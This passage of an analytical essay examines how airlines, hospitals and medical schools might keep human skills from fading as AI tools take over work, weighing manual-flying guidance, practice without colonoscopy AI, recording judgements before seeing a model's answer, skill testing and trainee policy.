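Institutions can try to preserve skill in several ways, but there is little evidence that any of them prevents experts from losing skill to AI. Researchers have tested whether people decide more accurately if they form their own view before seeing the machine's, and how long skills last after a training course. Most of the other measures are only recommendations. VietNamNet's *AI có làm 'thoái hóa kỹ năng' bác sĩ?*, a Vietnamese news article, says that no clinical trial has shown that any strategy prevents deskilling. A news article could easily miss a trial, but Mori, Kopylov and colleagues had to rely on expert opinion for the European endoscopy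 society's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* because prospective studies were lacking.

The most obvious measure is to have people do some of the work without the machine, and aviation has gone furthest with this. According to Informa Markets' *If pilots focus on flight path management instead of on automation…*, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, issued safety alerts about manual flying in 2013 and 2017. The FAA's later and more detailed guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and perhaps an entire flight. It also recommends that pilots practise with different parts of the automation switched off, such as the automatic thrust or the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer.

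The captain decides when to do this, based on the weather, the traffic, the time of day, the crew's experience and the state of the aircraft. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. This is reasonable, since a quota could push a crew into practising on a stormy night. But a pilot who dislikes flying by hand, and who may need the practice most, can always find a reason to put it off.

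The FAA's guidance treats manual flying as mental work as well as handling. Accident and incident reports show pilots making errors while flying by hand in abnormal events because their cognitive skills were weak. This fits the simulator study in which pilots kept their handling skills but lost track of the flight. The FAA therefore wants pilots to practise without aids such as the moving map. It also warns that the standard manual exercises are so familiar that they may not measure a pilot's underlying skill, and suggests surprising pilots with harder ones, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out with no flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control.

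Practising manual flying takes up an airline's simulator time and gives the crew more to do. The guidance on manual flying isn't legally binding, and it is based on studies of accidents and incidents, not on trials. Those studies show that poor manual skills contribute to accidents, but not how much practice would prevent them. In May 2026 AOPA, an American pilots' association, was still urging operators of turbine aircraft to pay attention to the guidance.

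### Practising on patients

A doctor who keeps up her skills by working without a useful program may harm her patient, whereas a pilot who flies a slightly clumsy approach in good weather harms nobody.

Suppose an endoscopist does 300 colonoscopies a year, 30 of them without AI to stay in practice. In pooled trials, doctors using AI found adenomas in 8 more patients out of every 100 than doctors without it. At that rate, two or three of the 30 patients will have adenomas that she misses but would have found with AI (30 × 0.08 = 2.4).

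If the program is out of action for 5% of the year, she will see 15 patients without it. If practice prevents a 6-point fall like the one in Poland, it will save about one of those patients from a missed growth (15 × 0.06 = 0.9), so the practice does more harm than good. To break even, she could practise on at most three-quarters as many patients as she sees while the program is down, and those patients already give her some practice.

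This leaves out any growths that a well-practised doctor catches while the program is running, which could change the answer. The program's benefit is also in doubt. Mori and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of non-randomised studies from ordinary practice in which these programs didn't improve detection. If that is right, the 30 patients lose nothing, but the hospital has little reason to use the program.

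For skills like this one, practising on recordings seems better. A doctor can look for growths in old colonoscopy videos without putting anyone at risk, and finding them is the part of the job that the program takes over. Recordings are less useful for skills that depend on touch or on talking to a patient. If a hospital wants doctors to practise on patients without a tool known to help, it should at least ask the patients first.

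Wachter thinks avoiding AI to protect doctors' skills would also be wrong. He calls American health care today "immoral" because it falls short on quality, burns out doctors and costs too much, so keeping it unchanged is not a neutral choice. This is a good argument against banning the tools, but not against spending an hour a month with recordings.

### Deciding before the machine does

People can also practise on every case if they commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes such a procedure for accountants. The accountant records her conclusion, the main evidence for it and her confidence from 0 to 100% before the software shows her the language model's conclusion. She makes her own decision and can then compare it with the model's. Her employer also gets a record of how she performs without help, which would otherwise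 require a separate test.

There is good reason to hide an AI model's answers from the people working with it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, of which it got 46 right and 76 wrong. People who saw the model's suggestions did much better than unaided people on the questions it got right, but no better on those it got wrong, where they adopted its answer more than half the time. Some of them would have got those questions wrong anyway. However, people who answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers didn't show the same pattern.

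In a comparison based on more than 50,000 human choices, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that combining independent judgements from people and an AI was more accurate than letting people decide after seeing the AI's advice. This held even when the AI explained its advice, except where people were no more accurate than a coin toss. People who saw the advice weren't good enough at telling good advice from bad, and overall they relied on it too little.

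Arithmetic shows how this could work. Take the clinician who is right 85% of the time and the tool that is right 92% of the time, with independent mistakes. If she decides first, they disagree in 20.6% of cases, and the hospital can send those to a second clinician. They agree on the right answer in another 78.2%. If the second clinician is also right 85% of the time, the final answer is right in

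0.782 + 0.206 × 0.85 = 95.7%

of cases, which is better than the tool alone. But he has to be right in more than 67% of the disputed cases to improve on the tool's 92%, and those may well be the cases that everyone finds hard.

Requiring people to record their own answer before seeing the machine's takes time, because they still do all the work the machine could have saved them. A hurried accountant may type in a careless guess, knowing the answer is about to appear. A person who has committed to a wrong answer may cling to it, which is one possible reason physicians gained so little from GPT-4. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* leaves open whether the procedure would reduce harmful reliance on the model or strengthen mistaken first impressions.

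The experiments measured accuracy, not whether people kept their skill. Making thousands of decisions probably preserves some skill, but to find out, researchers would have to follow people for months and then test them without the machine.

### Testing people without the machine

Wachter says airline pilots have to pass simulator tests every six months, and suggests that medical AI could periodically test or coach doctors as well as give them answers. For example, a scan-reading program could occasionally show a radiologist an old scan with a known diagnosis and withhold its own reading until she has given hers.

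Mori and colleagues recommend that hospitals monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce AI. They suggest that hospitals might also need a "washout period" without AI, to see how it has affected doctors' own ability. A hospital could consider withdrawing a program that had unwanted effects.

Comparing detection rates in colonoscopies done without AI would work better for a department than for one doctor. A hospital would need about 800 of these colonoscopies from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the one in Poland. An endoscopist who does 300 a year would take several years to provide them. Testing her on 100 recordings, each with a known growth, would reveal more. If she found 90 growths one year and 75 in a similar set the next, the drop would probably not be due to chance.

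But a doctor who knows she is taking a test will look as hard as she can. If the Polish doctors had become less attentive without losing any skill, they might all have passed. A hospital therefore also needs the detection rate from ordinary work. If its doctors do well on the recordings but find fewer growths on days when the program is off, they probably need reminders to look carefully rather than retraining.

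Nobody knows how often to test people's skills. The review *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that skill in emergency airway care and defibrillation declines four to six months after training, and skill in keyhole surgery after six to eight months. Skill in inserting a dialysis catheter lasts more than a year. *Simulation-based procedure training (SBPT) in rarely performed procedures* finds no consensus. Some studies report that people keep a skill for 14 months, while others report a decline after six months.

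Skills can fade quickly after refresher courses too. In *Effect of repeat refresher courses on neonatal resuscitation skill decay*, students practised reviving newborn babies. Two months after their first refresher, their average practical score had fallen from 16.3 to 14.8, although they started helping the baby to breathe sooner than before.

Most of this research followed novices or recent graduates, who had often hardly used the skill since training. A radiologist who reads scans with AI every day still gets some practice, so her skill may last much longer. These studies give a hospital reason to test more than once, but not to choose a six-month interval over a twelve-month one.

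### When trainees should start using AI

The European curriculum makes six recommendations. Endoscopists should have basic competence in standard procedures before they use AI, understand how it works, and get practical training with approved systems. They should also know about automation bias and the opposite tendency to dismiss a program after seeing it make a mistake, avoid relying only on AI, and have their results monitored. Between 90% and 99% of the experts who voted agreed with each one.

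Such high agreement is unsurprising, because few people would deny that endoscopists need basic competence. The curriculum makes no recommendation on the harder question of whether trainees should start with AI or learn without it first. It also says that no study in endoscopy or beyond has examined how to train people to work better with AI. There is reason to doubt that a course would be enough, because errors planted in a language model's output still misled trained physicians.

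*Training future endoscopists*, which surveyed American gastroenterology trainees, suggests that trainees begin without AI and use it more as their basic skills develop. Programmes would set clear standards for finding polyps unaided, which trainees would have to meet before using the tool. In *Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training*, Lei, Marlicz and colleagues (2026) prefer not to withhold AI. They cite a study in which endoscopists who trained with AI had higher long-term detection rates. They also compare it to a device that shows the endoscope's position inside the body, which trainees learn to use but can manage without. They suggest simulated cases in which the trainee and the AI disagree.

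Requiring trainees to meet a standard for unaided work seems safer, because students learned much less when they could ask a chatbot for the answer. But a polyp detector does less of the trainee's work than a chatbot, and Pedersen and colleagues found no clear sign that it harmed endoscopists with less experience. Hospitals could test whether early use of AI harms learning by randomly assigning new trainees to start with or without it, then testing all of them without it a year later. They could also combine the two proposals, because a trainee who has met the standard can still practise disagreeing with the machine.

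### Enough people to take over

Not everyone has to keep a skill, as long as the work can go to someone who has kept it. A hospital with 12 endoscopists could keep three in regular practice without AI. When the AI failed, those three would see the urgent patients and the hospital would rebook the rest. Open surgery could work in a similar way if a practised surgeon is always close enough to reach the operating theatre in time. This doesn't work for pilots, because a more practised pilot can't board during a flight.

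Keeping staff in practice means paying them to spend part of their week working more slowly than they could. A hospital may hesitate to do this when staff can take the skill to another employer. It also has to plan for the worst outage. Three practised endoscopists may be plenty when one machine breaks but far too few when a cyber-attack takes down every program for a fortnight. No trial has shown how many practised people an institution needs, but the number must depend on how long its outages last and how many patients can wait.

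Reviewing everything the machine does takes many more people than keeping a small group to take over when something fails. Sri Adusumalli, the chief health information officer of Penn Medicine in Philadelphia, told a panel reported by Becker's Health IT (2026) that relying on humans in the loop for safety is unsustainable because people are "terrible at vigilance" and "there are not enough humans". He is right about constant review, but his argument is much weaker against a small standby group.

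### What hospitals and medical schools were doing in late 2026

Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that by October 2026 hospitals were adding safeguards meant to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Dyrda (2026) reports in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* that Banner Health, an American hospital system, was reviewing every AI tool under a framework before it reached trainees. Eric Poon at Duke Health observed that "everybody is uncomfortable" when the AI isn't there, and he was still asking which skills doctors need to retain.

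Medical schools had more specific measures. At George Washington University, Rohini Ganjoo sometimes has students solve problems in class with their laptops closed. Youngjin Cho at the University of Georgia wrote guidance that students should think for themselves before using AI, then reflect on whether it helped them learn. At the University of Missouri, a committee reworked the curriculum to include AI while preserving critical thinking. Students there might have to work out which parts of an AI's output are accurate and which are made up.

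These measures are inexpensive and don't put patients at risk. Closing laptops gives students practice without the machine. Cho's rule is a classroom version of deciding before consulting the AI, but it depends on students following it unsupervised. The Missouri exercise is harder to judge, because students who don't yet know the medicine may be unable to spot a plausible fabrication. The AAMC article reports no results for any of these measures. A school could test them by teaching half of a year group this way and then giving the whole group the same exam without AI.
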